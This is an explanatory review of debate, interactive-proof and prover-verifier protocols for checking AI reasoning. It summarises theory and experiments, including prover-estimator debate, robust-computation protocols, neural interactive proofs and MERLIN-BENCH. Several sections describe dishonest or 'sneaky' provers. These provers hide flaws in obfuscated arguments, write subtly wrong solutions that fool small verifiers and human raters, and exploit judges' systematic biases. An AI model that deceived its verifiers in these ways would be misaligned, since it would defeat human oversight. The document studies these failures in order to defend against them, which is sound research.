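The sum-check protocol is difficult to apply to human judgements because its verifier must evaluate g at a point that may not correspond to anything a person can judge. In the earlier example, the verifier finished by calculating g(7, 10), although the original question concerned only zeros and ones. Suppose that g depends on a human judgement of a contract with two optional clauses, where 1 means that a clause is included and 0 that it isn't. A person can judge all four versions of the contract, but there is no version (7, 10). The verifier could calculate a value for that point from the four real judgements, but with 100 optional clauses this would take 2^100 judgements.

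This weakness extends beyond one protocol. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem are both false once computations can query a black box. The PCP theorem concerns formal proofs in a special encoding, which a verifier can test by reading just three randomly chosen bits.

Cryptographic arguments, which protect only against efficient provers, face the same problem. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that no succinct argument can verify all computations that query a random oracle, a function whose outputs are random but fixed in advance. This holds even if the prover and verifier interact.

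*How to Avoid Debate* gives the intuition. Suppose a computation asks a random oracle 1,000 questions and outputs whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. Changing any single answer changes the output, so a cheating prover needs to lie about only one. To be sure of catching the lie, the verifier would have to check all 1,000 answers, and the prover would have saved it no work.

Debate avoids this problem because the provers discuss only real cases. To settle a claim of the form "there is a clause such that for every reply there is a clause", one prover makes the choice at each "there is" and the other at each "for every". Their choices produce a complete contract, which the verifier can ask a person about. The second prover thus restores the power lost because of the oracle. If cross-examination is allowed and the provers have unlimited computing power, debate can decide any problem in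 NEXP, the class of problems with certificates that may be exponentially long.

The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute has turned this into a rule of thumb, which *How to Avoid Debate* quotes: "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize". The rule applies where people or other black boxes supply the judgements. When Lean checks the steps of a formal proof, the checker is a known program, so protocols that rely on algebra can still be used.

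### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, addresses arguments whose flaw neither side can find. The honest opponent only has to assign probabilities to the pieces of the argument and no longer has to locate the flaw.

1. The prover splits its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each of them is true.
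3. The prover picks one whose probability it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

In the factoring example, the dishonest prover claimed that a large number has no prime factor below X and none above X. An estimator that can't factor the number could give each claim a probability of one half. The prover can't factor it either, so it can only guess which probability is too low and which is too high. It wins about as often as it loses, so on average it gains nothing from the obfuscated argument.

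The soundness result generalises this by showing that whenever the prover lies, the estimator can efficiently find probabilities that the prover can't distinguish from the true ones. The proof constructs these probabilities by playing the prover against itself and correcting the estimates a little after each round. The prover's guesses about the direction of the remaining errors are then no better than chance, so its expected reward is close to zero.

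Completeness also requires an assumption called stability, which means that a small error in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not cause a large error in the probability of the main claim. Suppose a conclusion holds if at least two of three independent pieces of evidence do. If all three are true and the estimator gives each a probability of 90%, the conclusion should get 97%, so the error shrinks from ten percentage points to three. Now suppose a conclusion needs all of 100 claims, and all of them are true. An estimator that gives each claim 99% can, without inconsistency, give the conclusion 37%. The verifier is then misled about the conclusion, even though the estimate for any claim the prover could pick is off by only one point.

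An honest prover with a stable argument can guarantee itself some minimum reward. Together, the two results imply that the prover is honest at equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its strategy. The results describe incentives and don't limit the probability that a particular accepted argument is wrong. We can also infer little from them about models that are still far from equilibrium after training.

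Rewards also have to grow from round to round, so that the penalty for being exposed late outweighs everything the estimator gained earlier. The growth factor must be at least 1/ε, where ε is the size of the errors that the argument can withstand. If ε is 5%, rewards grow at least twentyfold per round, and those in the tenth round are more than 500 billion times as large as those in the first. Ordinary training seems unlikely to cope with such differences, and the researchers suspect that the protocol as written is too restrictive for practical training.

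In the online discussion of the paper, one critic praised the mathematics but argued that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments in methods that split questions recursively. The critic didn't think the protocol solved the original examples, because the difficulty there was to tell long, fragile honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and the stability assumption excludes those honest arguments. Someone replied that many people had seen obfuscation as a threat to soundness, so showing that it only threatens completeness is progress.

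Both points seem right, but the critic's point matters more for reasoning chains, because a proof that needs every step is the standard example of an unstable argument.

The researchers say they don't know how many questions have stable arguments. They prove that a stable argument exists when enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth, using majority votes to keep errors from growing. But someone has to know that the evidence is independent, and it is unclear whether people can judge this. The protocol also assumes that the two models have similar abilities and knowledge. A much stronger prover might find errors in the estimates that the estimator couldn't avoid.

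Systematic human error is another problem, which one of the researchers described in the discussion as a big issue. If people always find cheerful claims more plausible than gloomy ones, the prover can phrase its claims to take advantage of this. The estimator must then either disagree with the human judge or give probabilities that contradict each other.

### One prover and robust computations

Debate needs two models of equal ability, at least one of them honest. *How to Avoid Debate* (Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi, 2026) removes the second prover. The impossibility result rules out a protocol for all computations with an oracle, so the paper restricts either the computation or the oracle.

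Their first restriction is robustness. Let N be the number of oracle queries in a computation. The computation is ε-robust if, on every input, its output stays the same when at most εN of the answers change. Later queries may depend on earlier answers, and if a changed answer leads to different queries, the oracle's answers to those don't count toward the εN changes.

The cheaper of their two methods protects against provers that run in polynomial time:

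1. The prover carries out the whole computation, records all the questions and answers, and commits to this record by sending a short hash of it.
2. The prover shows that the computation gives the claimed output if the recorded answers are right. This part doesn't involve the oracle, so an existing cryptographic protocol can handle it.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries of the record at random. The prover reveals them, and the verifier puts the same questions to the oracle and compares the answers.

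If more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers are wrong, 2/ε random checks miss all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below 14%. If fewer are wrong, they can't have changed the output. For ε = 10%, the verifier needs 20 human judgements, whether the computation used a thousand or a million. The prover's time is polynomial in the size of the computation. Apart from cryptographic factors, the verifier's time grows only with 1/ε and the length of the input. The theorem gives a soundness error of at most 1/2, which repetition can reduce.

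The other method is sound against every prover, so it can't rely on the hash. It uses an interactive proof of proximity. The verifier reads only a few entries of a long record and has to reject the record only if it differs from every acceptable one in at least a fraction ε of its entries. Robustness makes this weak guarantee sufficient. The prover still controls the record, so the verifier queries the oracle about each entry it reads, and a doubly efficient proof confirms that the computation would have made those queries.

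The protocol needs more judgements when questions depend on earlier answers. With d levels of dependence, the prover sends a checksum of the record for each level, so that it can't change the record later, and the two parties run a proof for each level. The number of judgements then grows roughly with d/ε. If each of 1,000 questions depends on the answer to the one before, d is 1,000, and asking all the questions directly would take fewer judgements.

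The verifier's running time also contains a term proportional to εN times the depth of the computation. With ε fixed at 10%, this term grows as fast as the number of judgements. The protocol mainly saves human effort, which is usually scarcer than computing time.

### An oracle that is a polynomial

The second restriction requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial over a large number field, and the verifier must be able to ask for the polynomial's value at any point. This restriction does not limit the computation.

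The prover commits to two polynomials, G and F, where G(i) is the i-th question to the oracle and F(i) is the oracle's answer. The prover then shows that the computation accepts with these questions and answers. Finally, the verifier picks a random point u, obtains G(u) and F(u), and asks the oracle whether F(u) is the right answer to G(u).

As in sum-check, a false polynomial will almost always be wrong at a random point, so this single query tests all the answers together. With a million steps, an oracle of degree 1,000 and a field of 2^128 numbers, a false F would pass with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰, not counting the chance that someone breaks the cryptography. The computation doesn't have to be robust, because one false answer makes F wrong at nearly every point.

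Human judgement doesn't have this structure, as the contract with clauses (7, 10) illustrates. A database is more promising, because any table of zeros and ones extends to such a polynomial. But the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on every entry in the table, so someone the verifier trusts would have to compute it. Chen, Kalai and Xi regard the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

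### Robustness on two examples

Chen, Kalai and Xi consider robustness natural for human judgement, because an outcome that depends on a single fallible answer means little.

In the first, 1,000 judgements decide a verdict by majority. Suppose only 300 of them are really "yes". To get the verdict "yes", a prover has to falsify at least 201 answers, and 20 random checks would miss all of these about 1% of the time. The assumption works well here but not for close votes. If exactly 500 answers are "yes", one false answer is enough to change the verdict. Since robustness has to hold on every input, a plain majority vote isn't robust. The verifier could require at least 600 recorded "yes" answers and leave closer cases undecided. It could also estimate a simple average without a prover, by asking a few dozen of the questions itself. The protocol becomes useful when working out the questions or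 combining the answers takes a long computation.

The second case is a deduction of 1,000 steps, where each judgement is whether a step follows and a single false lemma invalidates the proof. The whole chain is already written out, so no question depends on the answer to another. But the prover can hide the false lemma by changing one answer from "doesn't follow" to "follows". The computation is therefore robust only for ε below 1/1,000, and every computation is robust there because the definition allows no changes. The verifier would need more than 2,000 random checks. With 20, it would find the false lemma 2% of the time.

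Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This doesn't help the deduction. With 11 people judging each step, there are 11,000 answers, and a prover can get the false lemma accepted by changing six of them, or about one in 1,800. However many people judge each step, the prover only needs to change slightly more than half the answers for one step, or about one in 2,000 of the total. Taking a majority vote among several separate proofs leads to the same fraction.

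The verifier needs a form of the proof in which one false lemma causes errors nearly everywhere. The PCP theorem provides such an encoding for formal proofs, but it is one of the results that fail when the steps depend on an oracle.

Debate works better for the deduction. If judgements are consistent, B points to the false lemma and the verifier checks it. If they are noisy, a proof that needs all 1,000 judgements has K = 1,000, so K² is a million and debate saves nothing. Redundancy does help here. Suppose the instructions call for the majority vote of 101 independent raters at each step, each of whom is right 90% of the time. A small shift in the raters' probabilities then hardly affects any majority, and K falls below 4. The protocol still has large constants and still needs an honest B.

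### Open problems

Several open problems concern structure that real arguments might have. The work on prover-estimator debate leaves open whether a weaker condition than having many independent pieces of evidence is enough for stable arguments to exist. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute want to know whether provers that cooperate instead of competing could reach PSPACE when an oracle is present. Chen, Kalai and Xi ask for a formal account of when redundancy makes a task robust, and for experiments to find which realistic tasks are already robust.

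These protocols also assume something that many uses of language models lack. The verifier has a description of the computation the prover should carry out, and lacks only the resources to run it. Someone who asks a model for a proof or a plan often has no such description. The debate protocol with a proposed solution partly addresses this, since the instructions can simply be to check the argument, but the argument then passes only if every step is correct.

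### Costs and assumptions

In the table, T is the number of steps, N the number of judgements, m the length of a question, n the length of the input, D the depth of the computation, and d the number of levels of dependent questions. The table gives resource requirements as orders of growth, leaving out logarithmic and cryptographic factors.

| Protocol | Provers | Honest prover's cost | Verifier's cost | Main assumptions |
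|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (2018) | Two, competing | Can be exponential | Polynomial time | One prover is honest and has unlimited computing power |
| Doubly-efficient debate, consistent judgement | Two, competing | T | Time m; a constant number of judgements | One prover is honest; a person could judge every step |
| Doubly-efficient debate, noisy judgement | Two, competing | K²T | Time K² + m; K² judgements | As above, with K well below √T |
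| Prover-estimator debate | Two, competing | Similar to the opponent's | Judging the claim at which the recursion ends | Similar abilities; a stable argument, needed for completeness |
| Robust computation, sound against every prover | One | Polynomial | Time d(εmND + m/ε + n); d/ε judgements | Output survives εN wrong answers |
| Robust computation, sound against efficient provers | One | Polynomial | Time m/ε + n; 1/ε judgements | Output survives εN wrong answers; secure hash functions |
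| Low-degree oracle, sound against efficient provers | One | Polynomial | Time n + m; one oracle query | Oracle is a low-degree polynomial, open to queries at any point; secure cryptography |

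## What experiments with trained provers and verifiers found

A protocol is useful for language models only if they can learn to follow it. In 2021, Cem Anil and colleagues made an early attempt to train this behavior with prover-verifier games, in which both players are neural networks. The prover sends one message about a yes-or-no problem, and the verifier answers after seeing both the problem and the message. Training rewards the verifier for correct answers and the prover whenever the verifier answers "yes". The verifier therefore has to learn to accept only messages that the prover can't write when the correct answer is "no".

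Anil and colleagues showed that the best strategies in this game form a valid proof system, provided that the verifier commits to its strategy first and that an error-free verifier is possible. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day show that this can fail once some error is allowed. In their example, one of four possible inputs has the correct answer "yes" and can be far more common than the others. When it is, the verifier gets its best average score by answering "yes" to almost everything, even though a valid proof system exists. Hammond and Adam-Day also note that Anil and colleagues tested only small models on small problems.

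### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) applies the game to large language models solving grade-school math problems. A prover writes a step-by-step solution, and a much smaller verifier scores how likely the answer is to be correct. The prompt assigns the prover either a helpful role, in which it must convince the verifier with a correct solution, or a sneaky role, in which it must do so with an incorrect one. These roles are close to Merlin and Morgana, but this verifier sees the whole problem, and the provers write their own evidence instead of selecting parts of the input.

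Training goes in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones. Its examples come from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The verifier stays fixed while the prover learns, by reinforcement learning, to get high scores in both roles.
3. Both models return to their original weights, and the new prover's solutions join the verifier's examples for the next round.

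All the models were from the GPT-4 family. The researchers added 100,000 synthetic problems to the school-level dataset. A program checked each solution by comparing its final answer with the known one, so a faulty chain that ended in the right answer counted as right. The experiment tested reasoning chains, but with one verdict per chain and no labels for individual steps.

The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds. To measure this, Kirchner and colleagues trained new adversaries that only played the sneaky role, using three different rewards, and counted the training steps until each found an exploit. For two of the rewards, an exploit meant that at least 95% of the adversary's solutions were wrong and that these scored as high on average as the helpful prover's correct ones. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, no adversary found an exploit within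 8,000 steps after the first round. When it had a thousandth, two of the three kinds of adversary kept succeeding until round 4.

Counting steps measures how much computation it takes to find a deceptive chain, which matters when Morgana has limited computing power. But the test allowed only 8,000 steps, and a longer run, or an attack that uses the verifier's weights, might succeed. Kirchner and colleagues define soundness against every prover in the helpful prover's model family, and they acknowledge that they have no simple way to test that. They describe their attacks as "far from complete", so the results apply only to the provers that were tested.

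Training became unstable and produced weak provers when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round, perhaps because a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a model so similar to it. The researchers can't rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused both failures.

The choice of reward mattered too. In the version that worked best, the reward penalized the prover for any solution with a below-average score, whether or not the solution suited its role (right for the helpful role, wrong for the sneaky one). Another version rewarded a convincing solution only if it suited the role. This seems closer to the goal, but the sneaky prover didn't consistently need more steps in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles drifted into different styles, so the verifier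 could tell them apart without learning to spot mistakes. That would resemble the code of sea and sky in the image classifier.

### Solutions that people can check

Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether people could follow the solutions by giving contractors 45 seconds to judge each one. They first trained a prover only to get right answers. It became very good at the problems, but it wrote longer solutions that solved each question in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. The contractors judged these less accurately and more slowly than the starting model's solutions, especially on problems the trained prover couldn't reliably solve.

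Training against the small verifier avoided this. From round to round, the helpful prover solved more problems, and the contractors judged its solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, and it solved substantially more problems. It still solved fewer than the prover trained only for right answers, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". They suggest that a model could avoid this shortfall by keeping its working separate from the proof it shows the reader, much as the greatest-common-divisor model did with its intermediate steps.

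The sneaky prover also improved. Its early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones had subtler flaws, such as translating a sentence into the wrong equation. The contractors still caught a fairly high share of the wrong solutions, but this share fell over the rounds. These results come from a pilot study that the researchers say had some design flaws. If the results are right, training a model to fool a small verifier also makes it better at fooling people.

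GPT-4 scored short portions of the sneaky solutions separately. The average score rose over the rounds, but the lowest score in each solution stayed very low, so the flaw was becoming isolated in an otherwise sound chain of reasoning. A verifier that checked each step might have caught some of the flaws that the small verifier missed when it judged whole solutions. But GPT-4 was probably also a stronger judge than the small verifier, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking in portions.

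### One message or several rounds

A longer exchange might protect the verifier better than a single message. Hammond and Adam-Day compare protocols in one framework that specifies who can send messages to whom, in what order, and what each agent gains. In every protocol, the provers can solve a task that the verifier can't solve alone, and their interests partly differ from the verifier's. The last column of the table gives the class of problems that each protocol can decide in theory, when the provers have unlimited computing power and the verifier runs in polynomial time.

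| Protocol | Provers | Exchange | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover-verifier game of 2021 | One | One message | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | Two, one of them chosen at random | One message | MA |
| Debate | Two, competing | Several rounds | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | One | Several rounds | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof with two provers | Two, with the same goal but unable to communicate | Several rounds | NEXP |

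Hammond and Adam-Day's own design, the neural interactive proof, scores the verifier on its worst cases instead of its average. The verifier tries to minimise the sum of its highest error on any "yes" input and its highest error on any "no" input, which are the classical completeness and soundness errors. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that the approximate equilibria of this game, with the verifier committing first, are exactly the proof systems in which the two errors add up to less than 1. But the theorem doesn't cover the models they trained, because training can't search all inputs for the worst one and their experiments used simpler methods that improve average performance.

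Their first task was to decide whether two graphs are isomorphic. They generated 10,000 pairs of graphs with about ten points each and gave the verifier a smaller network than the prover, so that it couldn't separate all the pairs alone. With the single-prover neural interactive proof, the verifier learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly. Debate, the two-prover version and the 2021 game brought no improvement. (Hammond and Adam-Day didn't run the Merlin-Arthur version on this task.)

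Asking questions helps the verifier in this task because it can pick a random vertex in one graph and ask the prover for the matching vertex in the other. The verifier can't ask questions in the 2021 game, and this strategy is harder to learn with two provers. Interaction helped most when the verifier was too weak to solve the task alone but strong enough to use the prover's replies.

In the other task, which was closer to everyday work, GPT-4o-mini was the verifier and had to decide whether a Python program met its written specification. GPT-4o played the provers. The dataset had 4,877 programming questions, each with one correct solution and one containing a subtle bug. GPT-4o-mini had inserted the bugs, typically by changing about seven characters. Messages could have up to 150 words. After each of eight training rounds, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the conversations in which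 they had earned a reward.

Every protocol did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone. The two neural interactive proofs gained the most, about 11% in accuracy. The Merlin-Arthur version, which uses a single message, gained less than either of them, and Hammond and Adam-Day don't rank it against debate in their discussion. It is also a weak test of the original idea, because the verifier saw the program as well as the message, and the provers wrote arguments instead of selecting parts of the code. The precision theorem therefore doesn't apply.

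Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each test case ten times and counted the cases in which the verifier was wrong every time. This count is useful because repeating the check can't remove such errors. Most protocols had fewer of these cases than the solo verifier, and the two-prover neural interactive proof had the fewest.

Debate suffered from a verifier that rejected too often. The debater arguing against a program only has to claim that one line has a bug, while the other has to defend every line. The training method made this worse because it kept only conversations in which the verifier decided correctly, and a verifier that seldom accepts produces few examples of correct acceptance. When the researchers replaced some of the verifier's decisions with the true labels during training, the solo verifier became much more accurate, and debate did particularly well as measured by the number of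 persistent errors. The ranking of the protocols may therefore reflect the training method as much as the protocols themselves. In a conference presentation of *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day concluded that training algorithms still need much improvement.

Other debate experiments are similarly hard to generalise. Hammond and Adam-Day describe a 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues that used untrained models. The judge did better with debate than with a single prover's arguments, but only slightly better than when working alone. In another experiment that year, Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained the provers. The judge became more accurate when two provers debated, but not when one argued alone.

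In the research note *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, choosing the best of ten candidate outputs raised accuracy by 20 to 40%, but in some cases this much optimisation was already enough to exploit the judge. A single accuracy figure may hide this kind of failure. *When does debate help a weak judge* notes that a lone prover can make judges more inclined to agree with it, so the direction of their mistakes matters as well as the number.

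### Verifiers without special training

*Trust but Verify*, by João Sedoc, Baotong Zhang and Dean Foster, tested whether existing models can act as prover and verifier without being trained for those roles. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five claims and a short explanation. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the claim it finds most suspicious. The prover may change its answer in response to a challenge. After 12 turns without a verdict, the answer counts as rejected. A user would rely only on answers that the verifier accepted and the prover never changed.

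The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder and broader test. Sedoc and colleagues mainly report the gap in accuracy between the accepted answers and the rest. The last two columns below, calculated from their published percentages, show how often the verifier accepted right and wrong answers.

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Accuracy if accepted | Accuracy otherwise | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
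|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 84.2% | 52.2% | 84% | 52% |
| GPQA | The same, with at least one challenge | 89.9% | 60.9% | 73% | 33% |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 97.6% | 62.8% | 54% | 5% |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 97.3% | 90.7% | 59% | 27% |
| Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | 22.3% | 23% | 33% |
| Last Exam | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | 41.4% | 37.1% | 69% | 65% |
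| Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 31.0% | 67% | 39% |

A verifier can accept right answers much more often than wrong ones and still have poor soundness. On GPQA, Haiku's acceptance rate was 32 percentage points higher for Sonnet's right answers than for its wrong ones, yet it accepted about half of the wrong ones. Most of the answers it accepted were right because most of Sonnet's answers were right. GPT-5.4-mini accepted only about two of 44 wrong answers, but it rejected nearly half of the right ones. Requiring Haiku to make at least one challenge lowered its acceptance rates for both right and wrong answers.

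On Humanity's Last Exam, the gap reversed for the Sonnet and Haiku pair and almost vanished for Opus and Sonnet. Sedoc and colleagues attribute this to the verifier's lack of knowledge. In their view, Haiku challenges answers it vaguely recognises and accepts those it can't evaluate at all. That may be part of the explanation, but Haiku accepted only 31% of the answers on this exam, compared with 77% on GPQA, so it didn't accept everything it failed to understand. If the Sonnet and Haiku pair answered all 513 questions, the reversal is also only about twice its standard error, so the evidence for it is borderline.

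For the strongest pair, the gap was 28 points. It was largest in mathematics, where 77% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 28% of the others. In engineering the gap was reversed, but there were only 25 questions. These results are consistent with the idea that a verifier needs to know the subject, but the three pairs differ in their provers as well as their verifiers. On GPQA, keeping Gemini as the prover and replacing Flash-Lite with the stronger GPT-5.5-pro as the verifier widened the gap from 7 to 17 points. However, the setup with the stronger verifier also allowed up to six attempts per question instead of one.

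Sedoc and colleagues suggest that a collapsing gap can warn users that problems are beyond the verifier's ability, even when no answers are known. As stated, this can't be right, because calculating the gap requires knowing which answers are correct, and a user with unsolved problems would see only the verifier's verdicts.

A method without any verifier did at least as well on GPQA. When Sonnet answered each question eight times and the user kept only unanimous answers, those answers covered 72% of the questions and were right 91.5% of the time. The deliberation with Haiku needed about three model calls instead of eight, and some of its mistakes were different. On the 107 questions that both unanimous sampling and the version with a compulsory challenge marked as reliable, Sonnet was right 96.3% of the time.

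Throughout these experiments, the prover defended the answer it rated best. Sedoc and colleagues state that their protocol does not protect against a prover that chooses its arguments to exploit the verifier's weaknesses. The acceptance rates for wrong answers therefore measure how often the verifier accepted the prover's honest mistakes, not the soundness error against a Morgana.

### Short arguments and long chains

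Arguments with three to five claims and solutions to grade-school problems are both very short chains. The main results of these experiments aren't broken down by chain length, so extending them to longer chains is risky.

Suppose Haiku's 84% acceptance rate for right answers on GPQA were for arguments of four claims, and each further four claims multiplied the rate by 0.84 again. A correct argument of 40 claims would then pass only about 17% of the time. We can't say whether the acceptance rate for wrong answers would rise or fall as arguments got longer. A false claim might cause contradictions in many later ones and so become easier to notice, or it might go unnoticed among 39 true claims.

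More rounds of conversation don't make the chain of reasoning longer. In the code experiment, the verifier can ask several questions, but they all concern one program and lead to one verdict at the end. In the deliberation protocol, too, the rounds cover the same few claims.

Researchers could measure the effect of length by choosing problems of similar difficulty whose solutions have, say, 5, 20 and 100 steps, and placing a single fault at a known position in each. They would also need to train a new adversary for each length, since one trained to hide a mistake in five steps may not exploit the extra steps in a longer chain. This would show whether the verifier's error rate on a first faulty step stays the same as chains grow, as the first-fault bound assumes.

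### Language models as honest provers

Even when the verifier is an ordinary program with proven soundness, a language model may not be able to do the honest prover's work. Shu and colleagues built MERLIN-BENCH to test whether it can. Each test gives a model a true statement, the rules of a protocol and access to a running verifier. The model can write and run its own code, and it passes if the verifier accepts within the limits on time and tools. The protocols have a soundness error of at most 2^−23, about one in eight million.

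The 100 cases cover 15 kinds of problem. In 36 cases the model sends a single certificate, and in 40 it must answer several rounds of questions. The remaining 24 use existing tools for formal proofs: Lean, the program verifier Dafny, and DRAT, a format for proofs that a logical formula has no solution.

The honest prover may need unlimited computing power to solve some of these problems in their general form, so the test cases need a structure that makes them tractable. An AI agent searches the literature for such a structure, then writes a program that generates instances with the structure hidden in them. In the graph non-isomorphism test, for example, a parity calculation on a certain local structure shows which graph the verifier renamed, so the model doesn't have to try every renaming. GPT-5.6 Sol then has to solve each case within ten minutes when given the secret, and at least one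 weaker model has to fail without it. People review the cases that pass.

Shu and colleagues tested ten models: three versions of GPT-5.6, two Claude 5 models, two versions each of DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3, and Kimi K3. They repeated the full test three times for two of the GPT models, with these average numbers of accepted proofs:

| Type of case | Cases | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
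| One certificate | 36 | 25.0 | 19.7 |
| Several rounds | 40 | 21.0 | 9.3 |
| Lean, Dafny and DRAT | 24 | 16.0 | 12.3 |
| All | 100 | 62.0 | 41.3 |

These scores depend on how the researchers chose the cases and aren't estimates of how often a model could prove a true statement in general. Sol may also have an advantage because it helped decide which cases were feasible. All the statements are true, so the benchmark measures only completeness.

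Some failures had little to do with mathematics. In the multi-round cases, Sol made protocol or tool mistakes in 17.5% of its runs and Terra in 45%. Sol had found the right method in eight of the cases it failed, and Terra in seven. Similarly, the greatest-common-divisor model often had the right answer but couldn't prove it.

Terra passed nine of these 40 cases without hints. Practical advice, such as keeping a record of the verifier's messages and leaving time for the final submission, raised this to 14. A hint about the general method did not change the total, although Terra more often chose a broadly correct approach. When the researchers explained how the instance was built and suggested a strategy, Terra passed 22.

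Tools made an even larger difference. On 18 of the single-certificate cases, Sol passed 12 with its usual tools and two when it could only talk to the verifier. Terra passed ten with tools and two without them. A model that has to do the honest prover's computation in written text alone would therefore fail most of these tests.

Experience with the abstract problems may help with practical ones. Shu and colleagues had a model write a study guide from its attempts at the abstract problems, then gave the guide to a model facing 48 Lean, Dafny and DRAT tasks. Terra's success rate was 51% with Sol's guide, compared with 36% with a guide written without such attempts. Sol's rate rose from 65% to 73%, but its results varied so much between runs that the increase could be due to chance.
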